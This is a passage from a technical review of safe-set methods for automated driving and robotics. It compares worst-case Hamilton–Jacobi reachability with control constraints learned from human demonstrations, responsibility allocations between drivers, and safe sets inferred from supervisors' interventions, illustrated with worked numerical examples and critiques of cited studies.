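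When both agents' control ranges shrink, the monotonicity result doesn't determine whether the safe set grows or shrinks. Several common rules restrict both agents, and Leung and colleagues (2021) show how to express them in the same equation. In their version of RSS, each car has only one permitted response, a fixed deceleration, so the maximum and minimum in the equation are each taken over a single control.

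Leung and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on their highway grid by comparing two restrictions on the cars' controls with the worst case. A rule that both cars keep their current speed and steering reclassified 1.49% of grid points as safe and 2.79% as unsafe. Their learned constraint reclassified 1.30% as safe and 0.15% as unsafe. It also restricts both cars, because it couples their controls and requires the ego car to choose a response that satisfies it. Restricting only the other car could not have made safe points unsafe, so the 0.15% must come from the ego car's lost options or numerical error.

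### Sources of error and their directions

Wrong control limits are one of several things that can make a safe set wrong. The table shows whether each error makes the set too small or too large. "Ego" means the ego agent's controls are inferred from the demonstrations, and "other" means the other agent's are.

| Source of error | Worst-case set | Set that relies on demonstrations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
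| Wrong bounds | Overconfident if they overstate the ego agent's controls or understate the other's, conservative in the opposite cases | The same | Conservative: a gap of 727 m to allow for ice (Koopman and colleagues) |
| Wrong model | Either direction | Either direction | Overconfident: the original RSS formula, which misses collisions during braking (Koopman and colleagues) |
| Missing emergencies | Overconfident if the model omits a hazard | Ego: conservative. Other: overconfident | Braking limit of 4.4 m/s² from highD (*A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*) |
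| Only accident-free records kept | Unaffected, unless engineers use the records to choose bounds | Overconfident about visited states and about other agents | No measured case, but a biased test on NGSIM (Leung and colleagues) |
| Demonstrators' skill or habits | Unaffected, unless a person has to carry out the escape | Cautious people: as for missing emergencies. Bold or skilled people: the reverse | Typical braking of 2 m/s² at traffic lights (*Simulation Study of a Traffic Light Assistant Based on Vehicle-Infrastructure Communication*) |
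| Different reactions to a robot | Unaffected within the physical bounds | Overconfident if people leave a robot less room, conservative if they leave more | Hypothetical only (Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues) |

**Wrong bounds.** The 727 m comes from an example where two cars travel at 25 m/s and the rear car reacts in half a second. Koopman and colleagues divide road conditions into ranges of braking ability and compute the worst case within each range. If the rear car may be on ice and brake at only 0.05 g (about 0.5 m/s²), and the front car may stop almost at once, the rear car needs a gap of 727.2 m. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the front car at no more than 1 g, the rear car needs 40.5 m.

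A single bound that covers every road would therefore be extremely conservative on most of them. Koopman and colleagues propose proving safety separately for each range and switching between ranges as conditions change. This allows a shorter gap between cars on a dry road, but the proof applies only if the car has selected the right range. They also note that a reasonable estimate of grip could still be overconfident. In snow, for example, an average value for the road would miss the difference between a front car braking on a cleared wheel track and a rear car, slightly to one side, with its tyres on ice.

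The computed safe set for the research car X1 was too large because the model overstated how fast the car could steer. A wrong guess about a demonstrator's goals can make an inferred set too small, as with the false constraint inferred from the driver who began braking 60 m from the wall.

Worst-case calculations can also omit emergencies that nobody thought to include. RSS assumes that when two cars travel in the same direction, the one ahead never rolls backwards. Koopman and colleagues imagine a front car that slides down an icy valley road, up the other side, and back down into the car behind, even though that car had left a large gap.

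In demonstrations, the omission is harder to notice because a dataset can be large and still contain little hard braking. Labels don't always reveal it. *Kinematic Discriminants of Deceleration Behavior Modes in Car-Following* (Laughter, 2026) analyses more than a million NGSIM observations and uses 0.5 m/s² as the threshold for deliberate hard braking. A car braking at that rate from 20 m/s would need 400 m to stop. An engineer who relied on the label alone could easily think the data covered emergencies.

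Keeping only accident-free records hides the failures of risky behaviour and preserves its successes. Suppose 1,000 drivers each follow another car at 3 m, and one crashes when the car ahead brakes hard. If the engineer discards that record, 3 m looks safe in all 999 that remain. Crashes may also contain the hardest braking in the data, so discarding them can lead the engineer to underestimate how hard cars can brake.

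The same selection can mislead engineers who are comparing safe sets. Leung and colleagues (2022) evaluated four sets on NGSIM data from a Los Angeles highway. They expected every recorded state to count as safe, because no collisions occurred. A negative value marks a state as unsafe, and the lowest values were −0.38 for the worst-case set and −0.37 for the learned one. The lowest value for the set based on both cars braking in a straight line was 0.13, and it was the only one of the four to classify every recorded state as safe.

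The braking rule came closest to what the researchers said they expected. But they interpret its high values as a sign that it is the most optimistic of the four rules and could make a vehicle overconfident. This seems right, because a state that didn't lead to a crash may still have been dangerous if the neighbouring driver could have swerved. The negative values may therefore be false alarms or correctly identified near misses, and we can't tell which from the records. Leung and colleagues (2021) had already warned that recorded paths may not be enough to answer such counterfactual questions, and proposed asking people to label how safe each situation was and what the drivers should have done instead.

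Control limits inferred from demonstrations reflect the demonstrators' skill and habits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a robotic car usually reacts faster than a person and can brake more effectively. Limits learned from ordinary drivers would therefore understate what the robot can do and make it too cautious. At 20 m/s, each tenth of a second of unnecessary reaction time adds 2 m to the following distance. Limits learned from a racing driver would make the robot too incautious if it couldn't reproduce the driver's steering. But if racing drivers were used to model other road users, the robot would be more cautious than ordinary traffic requires.

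People's behaviour around human drivers may not predict their behaviour around a robot. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a new driving policy that does something odd with a probability of 10⁻⁸, which confuses human drivers and causes an accident. A simulator that accurately reproduced traffic around the old policy could miss such accidents. They also expect overly defensive driving to confuse people, so a conservative safe set could make people behave differently from how they did in an engineer's recordings.

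Tests with recorded traffic can't detect such changes if the other cars don't respond. The human-driven car in the simulations by Li and colleagues would have followed the same path whether the robot car yielded, braked suddenly or drove erratically.

### Is the worst case always cautious, and the learned set always risky?

When the uncertain controls belong to another agent, it is partly true that worst-case sets err only toward caution and learned sets only toward risk. If the physical bounds on those controls are right, narrowing them can only add states to the safe set that are unsafe under the full physical range.

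A worst-case computation covers only the range of disturbances the engineer specifies, and that range can be as narrow as the engineer likes. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) treats a system without disturbances as the special case in which the disturbance has only one possible value. A solver can use that single value as easily as a wide range. If the engineer assumes that the car ahead never exceeds 3 m/s², the solver will correctly compute the worst case under that assumption and return a gap of 3 m.

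The calculation also adds no safety margin of its own, because it returns the least conservative set that the model allows, as *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) notes. At the boundary of that set, the car has no spare braking capacity. Any error that overstates the car's abilities therefore makes the set too large, as it did for X1.

Learned sets are often too cautious. Examples are the 66.7 m stopping distance and the ring-shaped set from expert demonstrations that excluded the clearly safe region in its centre. An engineer can often discover such errors in normal use, because the safety filter keeps intervening when nothing is wrong. The error in the 3 m gap is harder to discover, because the ego car can follow at that distance for years without incident until a car ahead brakes harder than the demonstrators did.

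## Recomputing reachability with the controls people are seen to use

The 3 m gap in the car-following example came from applying one braking limit, taken from gentle driving, in every state. But people's controls depend on the situation. A driver who changes lanes freely on an empty road won't swerve into an occupied lane, and a driver who usually brakes gently may brake hard when the car ahead stops. A control range that varies with the state could exclude the swerve and still include the hard braking.

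Leung and colleagues (2021) first set such ranges by hand. In their merging example, they reduce the steering and acceleration limits of the car already in the lane because they consider it less responsible for avoiding a collision. The merging car keeps its full controls but has a lower top speed. In another example, each car's steering limit shrinks as its speed rises, to a fifth of the full limit at top speed. The researchers suggested learning such limits from data, and Leung and colleagues (2022) did so. Their method fits a constraint on controls to records of safe driving, then solves the Hamilton–Jacobi game under that constraint.

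### From safe driving to allowed controls

A control barrier function h limits how fast a system may approach danger by requiring ḣ ≥ −α(h). In the wall example, h was the stopping margin, which someone had to derive from the car's brakes. Leung and colleagues (2022) start from the obstacle's position alone, because drivers all avoid the same obstacle and differ only in how they approach it. However, if b is the distance p to the wall, its rate of change is −v, which doesn't include the braking deceleration u, so a condition on that rate doesn't limit braking.

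A high-order control barrier function gets around this by applying the barrier condition twice. Suppose α multiplies its input by the same number k both times. Then the two conditions are

ψ = ḃ + kb = kp − v ≥ 0

ψ̇ + kψ = u − 2kv + k²p ≥ 0

The first condition limits the car's speed at each distance, and the second sets a minimum for its braking. With k = 0.2 per second, a car travelling at 20 m/s must stay at least 100 m from the wall. It must brake at no less than 2 m/s² at 150 m and 4 m/s² at 100 m. With k = 0.3 per second, a car at the same speed may come as close as 66.7 m, and at 100 m it needs to brake at only 3 m/s². Each value of k therefore gives a set of allowed controls for every state, and a larger k describes a bolder driver.

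The method searches for the parameters that fit the records most tightly. Suppose the only record shows a driver 100 m from the wall, travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 4 m/s².

| k | Value of ψ | Braking beyond the required minimum | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −10 | 1 m/s² | About 10 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | Almost 0 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 1 m/s² | About 0.002 |

The penalty has five terms, averaged over all records. One applies when the recorded control breaks the control condition, and another when ψ is negative, meaning the recorded state lies outside the set. The method needs both terms. In the example, the driver brakes harder than k = 0.1 requires, so only the negative ψ shows that this k is too cautious to describe the driver.

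Two more terms penalise slack in the same two quantities. Without them, a very large k would satisfy every record and rule out almost nothing. Both terms use the tanh function, which levels off at 1, so a car that is far from the obstacle and moving away has little influence on the fit. The fifth term penalises large parameter values, which also discourages a steep α.

The table uses the weights from the researchers' test with a circular obstacle, which were 1 for violations and 0.001 for the other three terms. With these weights, a violation of 1 m/s² in one record counts as much as the maximum slack penalty in 1,000 others. A few bold drivers can therefore loosen the constraint considerably, though the fit may still leave some of their records outside it. The demonstrations in that test came from a planner with known α functions. Fits with linear, power and mixed functions closely reproduced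 the planner's behaviour, but a fit with a cubic function did not.

Robey and colleagues use a learned barrier function directly as the safety mechanism. Leung and colleagues (2022) consider barrier functions poorly suited when another driver's behaviour is uncertain, so they use theirs only to restrict the controls in the reachability calculation.

### Fitting the constraint to two drivers

With two cars, b is positive outside an ellipse around the ego car that extends 5.4 m forwards and backwards and 2.4 m to each side. The control condition now includes both drivers' controls, so whether one driver's control is acceptable depends on what the other does.

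The demonstrations come from a driving simulator in which two people had to swap lanes within a short distance, and it was unclear at the start who would pass whom. Schmerling, Leung and colleagues (2017) collected 1,105 such runs from 19 pairs of drivers for *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction*. They wanted to model decisions on a time scale of about a second, and explicitly excluded emergency collision avoidance. The data therefore only partly suit Leung and colleagues (2022), who want to know which controls people use when their safety is threatened.

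Fitting the constraint requires the other driver's control at each recorded moment. The simulator data included these controls, but Leung and colleagues treated them as unobservable, as they often are on real roads. They used a neural network to predict a range of likely controls from the previous ten time steps, then fitted the constraint using the least favourable control within three standard deviations of the mean prediction.

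The constraint has to allow what the recorded drivers did even under this pessimistic assumption, so it will tend to be looser than one fitted to the true controls. A looser constraint keeps more of the worst case's caution. But if the network's range does not include what the other driver did, the constraint could be too tight.

### Why the other driver has to move first

The standard game lets the other driver respond to the ego car's control, which is usually an advantage. But when both drivers share a constraint, moving second can become a disadvantage, because the second driver has to make sure that the pair of controls satisfies it.

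Suppose the ego car A chooses u_A to maximise u_A + 2u_B, which represents the rate at which safety improves, and the other car B chooses u_B to minimise it. Both controls must lie between −1 and 1 and satisfy u_A + u_B ≥ 0.

If A moves first, B will answer any u_A with −u_A, which gives a result of −u_A, so A's best choice is −1. B then has to choose 1 to satisfy the constraint, and the result is −1 + 2 = 1. If B moves first, it chooses −1, A has to answer with 1, and the result is 1 − 2 = −1.

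If the ego car (A) moves first, the safe set would include states that are safe only if the other driver (B) compensates for the ego car's dangerous move. Leung and colleagues (2022) therefore let B move first, which makes the ego car responsible for satisfying the constraint.

They prove that this is never the less cautious order when the constraint and the objective are both linear in the controls:

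1. Start with A moving first and B limited to responses that fit A's choice.
2. Let B use any control for which A would have some acceptable partner control. This gives B more options, so the value can only fall or stay the same.
3. Neither choice now limits the other, so by the minimax theorem the order makes no difference, and B can move first.
4. Limit A to controls that fit B's choice. This takes options from A, so the value can again only fall or stay the same.

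The constraint still requires B to leave A at least one acceptable response. Suppose B could physically choose −2. Without the constraint, B would choose −2 and A would choose 1, for a value of −3. With the constraint, B can't choose −2, because A would need a control of 2 to bring the sum up to zero, so the value is −1. The learned method is less cautious here because it assumes that no driver will leave the ego car without an acceptable response.

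A shared constraint can also hurt the ego car. Suppose both ranges are −1 to 1 again, but the constraint is u_B − u_A ≥ 0. B can then choose −1 and force A to choose −1 too, which gives a value of −3. Without the constraint, A would answer with 1, which gives a value of −1. States that are safe under the worst-case calculation can therefore count as unsafe under the learned constraint.

### How much the unsafe set changed

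The comparison on the highway grid covered speeds of 15 to 30 m/s and headings up to 72° to either side. The table gives percentages of all grid points, with the worst-case set as the reference.

| Assumption | Unsafe in total | Changed from unsafe to safe | Changed from safe to unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 10.92% | – | – |
| Learned constraint | 9.77% | 1.30% | 0.15% |
| Both cars brake in a straight line | 11.92% | 1.52% | 2.52% |
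| Both cars keep their speed and steering | 12.22% | 1.49% | 2.79% |

The researchers describe their set as less conservative than the common alternatives, and its unsafe region is smaller in total. However, both simple rules free slightly more of the worst-case unsafe region than the learned constraint does. Their unsafe sets are larger overall only because they also mark many more states as unsafe that the worst case treats as safe. The learned set is better described as a small correction to the worst case than as a replacement for it, since the two differ at 1.45% of grid points, compared with 4.04% for the braking rule and 4.28% for constant speed and steering.

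A small share of the grid can matter a great deal on the road, because the percentages count every grid point equally, while cars on a highway spend a lot of time side by side and almost none at 72° to one another. In the plotted slice, with the ego car at 18 m/s and the other at 25 m/s, the learned unsafe set is much narrower sideways, so it no longer covers cars in the next lane. The researchers also show the other car approaching from behind. In the worst case, it accelerates as hard as possible, which the learned constraint excludes.

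The two sets differed much less on real traffic. On the collision-free NGSIM records, their lowest values differed by only 0.01. The fifth percentile was 0.24 for the worst-case set and 0.23 for the learned set, and the medians were 4.04 and 4.17. Both sets therefore marked fewer than 5% of the recorded states as unsafe, and the learned constraint hardly changed the values of the most dangerous states. For safer states, it moved the values closer to those of the constant-motion rule. The paper doesn't report how many alarms each set would have raised, so the evidence that the learned set would interrupt ordinary driving less often comes mainly from the grid.

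No one used the learned set to control a car, even in simulation, so the results don't show whether a filter based on it would prevent collisions or how other drivers would respond. The records also have no labels showing whether a freed state was safe. The grid comparison measures how much less conservative the learned constraint is, but the paper doesn't measure the added risk.

### Narrowing behaviour without learning a control constraint

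*Empirical reachable sets* work directly with recorded trajectories. Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets*, were inspired by Volvo's City Safety system. Below 35 mph, that system computes everywhere the car could reach in the next half second and checks for objects there. At higher speeds this region becomes too large to be useful, so Driggs-Campbell and colleagues look for the part that drivers are likely to use.

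Their method shifts all recorded trajectories to the same starting point and draws an upper and a lower boundary around them. Each trajectory has a yes-or-no variable that decides whether the boundaries must enclose it. An optimiser finds the smallest area that contains at least a chosen share of the trajectories. There are about 17 trillion ways to leave out 10 trajectories from 100, so trying every combination is impractical. The researchers instead rewrite the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which standard solvers can search much more efficiently.

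Suppose nine of ten drivers stay within 0.3 m of the lane's centre over two seconds, and the tenth drifts 1.5 m to the left. A set that contains all ten is 1.8 m wide at that point, but one that needs to contain only nine is 0.6 m wide. The optimiser therefore leaves out the drifting driver, the one a neighbouring car most needs to worry about. In general, it saves the most area by removing the most extreme trajectories, whether they are recording errors or real emergencies.

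Driggs-Campbell and colleagues reduce this problem by building separate sets for different modes, such as attentive and distracted driving, or keeping and changing lanes. A driver who drifts while texting may then be typical of the distracted mode. But the car has to recognise the mode correctly, and the method assumes that drivers within each mode behave in broadly the same way.

Li and colleagues also use modes, but theirs restrict the other driver's controls in the reachability calculation. The six modes are slowing down, driving steadily, speeding up, turning left, turning right and going round a roundabout. The researchers clustered 4,276 pairs of acceleration and turn rate, and drew a rectangle around each cluster to set the control range for each mode. The pairs came from a prediction algorithm trained on real traffic, so the ranges are not based on direct observations. While driving,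 the car predicts the other driver's path, identifies the mode and looks up the tube for it. If the predicted controls fit no mode, the car uses the full physical range.

Li and colleagues state the guarantee as a probability, the product of the probability of the predicted path and the probability that this path belongs to the chosen mode. If these are 90% and 80%, the guarantee is only 72%. The second probability is oddly defined, because when controls fit two overlapping rectangles, the formula gives the higher probability to the mode whose edge is closer. Controls well inside the left-turn range but barely inside the roundabout range would therefore count as more likely to belong to the roundabout mode.

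Switching modes creates a further risk, because each tube is computed as if the other driver will stay within one range of controls from then on. Suppose the ego car follows at 3 m, as in the earlier example, because the car ahead is predicted to brake only gently. If the prediction then changes to hard braking, the filter will switch to the right tube, but the ego car will already be inside it.

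The simulations don't test this risk, because the predictions were always correct. The ego car also had a target speed of only 2 m/s. The narrower filter did worse than the worst-case filter in one of the six cases, with an average deviation from the planned path of 3.39, compared with 2.01. The car avoided the other vehicle by moving to the kerb, and the separate filter for kerbs then pushed it further from its path.

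Leung and colleagues argue in a poster on their 2022 method that a car needs a safety check independent of its prediction model, because predictions are sometimes wrong and the planner may react too slowly. Their method uses predictions to fit the constraint, but the safe set is fixed afterwards. An error in the fit then affects every trip in the same way, whereas an error in Li and colleagues' method may last only until the next prediction.

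### Learning who gives way

Leung and colleagues (2022) make the ego car responsible for satisfying the shared constraint and leave the division of responsibility to future work. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides the barrier condition between drivers.

Suppose the controls of two drivers, A and B, must together contribute at least 2 units to satisfy the barrier condition. Under an even split, each driver must contribute 1 unit. If the learned responsibility shifts 0.6 units from B to A, then A must contribute 1.6 and B 0.4. In the worst-case version, A must make up for the most harmful thing B could do, so if B could take away 3 units, A would have to contribute 5. Cosner and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if every driver contributes their share. If A contributes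 1.6 but B contributes nothing, the total falls short of 2 and the proof no longer applies.

Cosner and colleagues learned the shares from the Boston part of nuScenes, a public dataset of real driving. A neural network takes an image of the scene and the two cars' relative state, and outputs each car's share of responsibility. It learns the largest shares that the recorded drivers still satisfy. They acknowledge that the data doesn't distinguish what drivers preferred to do from what they had to do. The learned shares match ordinary expectations. For example, a car is more responsible for avoiding the vehicle in front than the one behind.

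Unlike the 2022 method, this one was used in a closed-loop test, in which the filter's corrections affected what happened next. Cosner and colleagues ran 120 ten-second scenarios in simulated traffic and added 1 m/s² of acceleration to the driving controller's commands so that the filter would have something to correct.

| | Worst case | Even split | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driving that breaks the constraint | 43.99% | 8.13% | 9.51% |
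| Safety violations in simulation | 0.833% | 2.50% | 0.833% |
| Time off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Distance covered | 290.21 | 309.21 | 307.84 |

The learned filter covered 6% more distance than the worst-case filter, with the same rate of safety violations. If the violation rates count scenarios, each of these filters had a violation in one scenario out of 120, and the even split had violations in three. A difference of two scenarios is too small to show that the learned shares are safer than an even split. The simulator was also designed to imitate human driving, so the test provides little evidence about drivers who don't do their part. The first row is stronger evidence that worst-case caution differs from normal practice, because people broke the worst-case constraint in 44% of the validation data.

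*Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung, 2024) defines responsibility as a driver's willingness to depart from the control they would prefer. Each of two drivers has a weight γ, and the weights add up to 1. In the model, the drivers choose the controls that satisfy the shared barrier condition with the smallest weighted sum of squared departures, so a lower weight means more responsibility. If the drivers have to give up 3 units between them, and A has a weight of 1/3 and B of 2/3, then A gives up about 2 units and B about 1.

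Remy and colleagues fitted these weights to the same lane-swapping data that Leung and colleagues used in 2022. When a faster car started behind a slower one, it usually overtook, and the model learned that the slower car gives way. When both cars started side by side at the same speed, the driver who went first varied. The model then gave both drivers equal responsibility in every state, although one of them probably gave way in each run. A planner that relied on this average could wrongly assume that the other driver would do half of the evading, when that driver would do none.

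The weights also depend on what each driver wanted to do, which nobody recorded. Remy and colleagues wrote formulas by hand for the preferred steering and acceleration. If a driver wanted to go slowly anyway, the model would wrongly count this preference as consideration towards the other car.

In the Boston data, the car behind bears more responsibility, whereas in the lane-swapping data the car in front usually gives way to a faster car behind it. These results are compatible because following a car differs from swapping lanes with it, and the two papers define responsibility differently. Still, applying shares of responsibility learned in one situation to another would be risky. If the front driver expects the rear car to yield and the rear driver expects to be let through, neither will slow down.

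### Reasonably foreseeable behaviour, and drivers who break the rules

Leung and colleagues (2022) describe the learned constraint as a model of "reasonable foreseeable behaviors", and they cite IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard on the assumptions in safety models for automated driving. The aim is to agree on a minimum set of assumptions about other road users, so that a safety model has to allow for what people can reasonably be expected to do, but not for everything that is physically possible. For instance, it would have to allow for hard braking by the car ahead, but probably not for an instant stop.

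The hard part is setting a reasonable limit on the behaviour expected from other drivers. The learned constraint bases this limit on what drivers did in collision-free records, and then relies on others leaving the ego car an acceptable response. This confuses common, responsible and foreseeable behaviour. Drifting out of a lane while texting is irresponsible and may be absent from a small dataset, but regular drivers can foresee it. A constraint learned from careful drivers would exclude this behaviour, even though a safety model ought to account for it.

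Leung and colleagues acknowledge that the safety assurance no longer holds if a driver breaks the learned constraint. In the earlier numerical example, B could physically choose −2, but the constrained game limited B to −1 or above. If B chooses −2, the value is −3, as in the unconstrained game. The ego car may have entered that state only because the constrained calculation classified it as safe. The researchers suggest adding a separate detector for unusual behaviour, but if the warning comes after the other car has started to swerve, the ego car may have no guaranteed escape.

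A broken assumption doesn't always lead to a crash. Unlike the opponent in the worst-case game, a driver who drifts out of a lane will often correct the mistake or respond to a horn. The risk in the freed states depends on how often drivers break the constraint there and how often the ego car would still escape. Leung and colleagues measured neither. Their set is easier to justify for judging recorded driving, where a wrong label can't cause a collision, than as a filter for determining when a car can drive less cautiously.

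## Inferring a supervisor's safe set from interventions

When a supervisor takes over from a robot because it seems about to crash, the intervention shows that they considered that state dangerous, information that records of safe driving never provide. The supervisor can be wrong, because their judgement depends on what they think the robot can still do to avoid the crash.

McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, studied people who supervise several robots at once. Each robot avoids the obstacles it detects, but it sometimes misses one, and the supervisor has to step in. The supervisor can't see what a robot has detected and has to infer it from the robot's motion. If a robot turns later than the supervisor thinks possible, the supervisor will step in even though the robot was about to turn by itself. Each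 false alarm takes the supervisor's attention away from the other robots.

### A safe set computed from a mistaken model

In this model, the supervisor solves the same Hamilton–Jacobi game as an engineer, but with the wrong dynamics. The supervisor intervenes when their own value function falls to some margin μ, with random error from perception and reaction time. A supervisor who underestimates how sharply a robot can turn will expect it to turn earlier. In effect, they leave out some of the robot's available controls, which can only shrink the safe set they compute.

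To find out what the supervisor believes, the method computes a library of value functions, one for each assumed level of agility. It then looks up the value of every state in which the supervisor intervened. Under the right candidate, these values should all be close to μ. The method assumes they follow a normal distribution, so the best estimates of μ and the variance σ² are simply the mean and variance of the values. Substituting these estimates into the normal density gives each candidate's maximum likelihood for n interventions:

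L* = (2πeσ²)^(−n/2)

The most likely candidate is therefore the one whose values vary least.

Suppose a supervisor watches cars drive towards a wall and intervenes when they are 22 m away at 10 m/s, 42 m away at 15 m/s and 72 m away at 20 m/s. For an assumed braking limit b, the value at distance p and speed v is the stopping margin p − v²/(2b).

| Assumed braking | Value at 10 m/s | Value at 15 m/s | Value at 20 m/s | Mean | Standard deviation |
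|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | −3.0 | −14.3 | −28.0 | −15.1 | 10.2 |
| 3 m/s² | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| 6 m/s² | 13.7 | 23.3 | 38.7 | 25.2 | 10.3 |

This supervisor behaves as if the cars could brake at only 3 m/s² and should have about 5 m to spare. If the cars can brake at 6 m/s², none of the three interventions was necessary.

Because the method compares values, not positions, it can favour a value function that hardly changes from state to state. For example, a robot that couldn't turn would drive through the centre of any obstacle it was aimed at, so all such states would have the same negative value. That robot's value function would fit perfectly without explaining when the supervisor stepped in.

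The full method adds a prior that removes this case by ruling out negative margins. The prior also rules out any candidate whose unsafe set doesn't contain the physically unsafe set. In the wall example, this excludes any braking limit above 6 m/s². Interventions can therefore make the robot more cautious than the physical safe set requires, but they can't extend the learned safe set beyond the physical one. Suppose a supervisor believes the cars can brake at 8 m/s² and intervenes only when a car moving at 20 m/s is 25 m from the wall. The closest permitted candidate is 6 m/s² with no margin, so the filter would still brake at 33.3 m.

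### Fewer false alarms, but no more trust

McPherson and colleagues recruited 12 people to supervise simulated robots. The participants first drove a robot for a minute to learn how it moved. They then watched robots approach obstacles and chose when to intervene, and the researchers fitted a safe set to each person's choices.

In the final task, robots crossed a screen with ten obstacles and failed to detect an obstacle in 20% of encounters. Participants lost points for each crash and half as many for each obstacle they removed. A new obstacle replaced each removed one, so nobody could win by clearing the screen. Each participant supervised three types of team. One used the standard safe set, computed from the true dynamics, another used the set learned from that participant, and the third used the true dynamics but treated obstacles as twice their real size.

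| Safe set | Mean false alarms per trial | Relative to standard | Predicted from earlier interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned | 7.31 | 58.3% | 55.4% |
| Doubled obstacles | 4.68 | 37.3% | 29% |

The predictions come from counting the earlier interventions at states that each set classifies as safe, since a robot would drive through these states and alarm the supervisor again. The results roughly match the predictions, which supports the model.

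The learned set produced significantly fewer false alarms than the standard set (p = 0.0328), and so did the doubled obstacles (p < 0.01). The difference between the two was not significant. A generic margin, which needs no data about the supervisor, therefore did at least as well as a personal one. The learned set allowed shorter detours than the doubled obstacles for 9 of 11 participants, but participants showed no preference for it (p = 0.8). They also didn't trust it significantly more than the standard set (p = 0.21).

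The learned set could have reduced false alarms further. The robots turned at the estimated margin μ, and under the model, half of the supervisor's interventions would come before that point. Turning at μ + 2σ would avoid over 97% of the intervention states but lengthen the detours, and shorter detours were the learned set's main advantage.

The researchers excluded participants whose learned sets were not more cautious than the standard one, rather than applying the prior to agility. This left 11 people in the main analysis. The study therefore provides no evidence about supervisors who overestimate a robot, for whom the prior matters most. Of the remaining participants' 440 interventions, 43 came late, when the robot was already in the standard unsafe set and was no longer guaranteed to avoid the obstacle.

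### People step in for other reasons

The only reason for participants in that study to intervene was to prevent a crash. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. The researchers scored each state by how close an expert policy would be to finishing the task. By this score, the robot's actions were about as good just before takeovers as at other times. Takeovers instead followed steps in which progress had stalled or reversed.

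A model based on recent progress predicted held-out takeovers better than one based on the quality of the current action. It predicted 61% of them, compared with 45% for the other model, but only 17.5% of the takeovers it predicted happened. This result doesn't refute the model of McPherson and colleagues, because the score measures progress rather than danger, and the researchers had asked participants to step in when progress was poor. But a safe set fitted to these takeovers could exclude harmless states in which the robot was just stuck.

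The instructions in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) mix different reasons for intervening even more. Its five participants were to intervene when the predicted behaviour looked unsafe or illegal, or was not what they wanted. A learner that treated all these interventions as signs of danger would infer safety limits that partly reflect personal preferences.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) requires less of the supervisor, who watches a robot and stops each run when it becomes unsafe but doesn't have to take control. The method then flags any new state within a certain distance of a state where the supervisor stopped a run. It sets this distance so that, on average, it misses at most a chosen share of the runs that the supervisor would have stopped.

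In one test, one of the researchers, acting as the only annotator, watched 200 simulated drone flights and stopped the 45 that seemed unlikely to pass through a gate. The guarantee is relative to this person's judgement. An annotator who stops flights early will produce a larger unsafe region, and the method can't be relied on to flag a danger that the annotator overlooks. If two annotators disagree, Feldman and colleagues suggest combining their unsafe regions so that the robot avoids both.

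Stops also reflect how one controller fails. In a separate simulation, which used collisions instead of human stops, a drone controller crashed in 52% of runs. Forbidding it to enter the learned region reduced the crash rate only to 32%, because the drone hit the corners of obstacles instead. Steering it back towards earlier safe flights when a warning appeared reduced the rate to 14%.

### When a person's beliefs should govern

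*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) points out that a robot that never causes harm can still feel unsafe if people can't predict what it will do. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) adds a personal parameter to a physical measure of safety to account for such differences. In its simulated rescue, predictable robot behaviour made participants feel safer, but repeated exposure made those who played the casualty feel less safe. A safe set fitted to someone's beliefs can therefore go out of date, or stop applying when that person's role changes.

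A robot should enter only states in the physical safe set, because a supervisor's confidence doesn't change the robot's stopping distance. Within that set, the robot should take a person's beliefs into account if their reaction has consequences. For example, a supervisor may take over unnecessarily, or a pilot may switch off a system that seems to intervene for no reason. If nobody is watching or nearby, adapting to human beliefs only makes the robot slower.

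Correcting the supervisor's belief may also be better than accommodating it. In McPherson and colleagues' task, a display showing which obstacles each robot had detected would probably prevent many of the false alarms without making the robots take detours.

### A safety filter for racing drivers

A driver who shares control with a filter has a different problem from a supervisor, because the filter changes the driver's own control inputs. In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) built a filter for a realistic racing simulator and tested it on 83 people.

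The filter's safety margin is the distance to the edge of the track or the nearest opponent, whichever is smaller. A neural network, trained by trial and error for more than three weeks, estimates Q(x, u), the smallest margin the car will reach if it uses control u now and the best controls afterwards. V(x) is the highest Q that any control can achieve. The filter accepts the driver's input if

Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x)

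with γ = 0.7. This is a barrier condition for a system that moves in discrete steps, and checking it requires no equations for the car. If the best controls would keep the car 2 m clear, the filter accepts any input that still leaves 1.4 m.

If the driver's input fails the test, the filter tests 2,000 mixtures of that input and the network's safest control, and uses the acceptable one closest to the driver's input. Arrows on the screen show the correction. A determined driver could still use up 99% of the margin in 13 steps, which take 0.43 seconds because the filter runs 30 times a second. The filter is smoother than one that intervenes only at the boundary, but it doesn't intervene long in advance.

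The researchers compared the smooth filter with a last-resort filter, which leaves the driver alone until V reaches zero and then takes full control. Both filters used the same network, so any difference comes from how they intervene. Of the 83 drivers, 29 used the smooth filter, 29 used the last-resort filter and 25 had no assistance. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes in their assigned condition, then another five without help. To control for a placebo effect, the researchers told all groups that they might receive assistance in the middle session.

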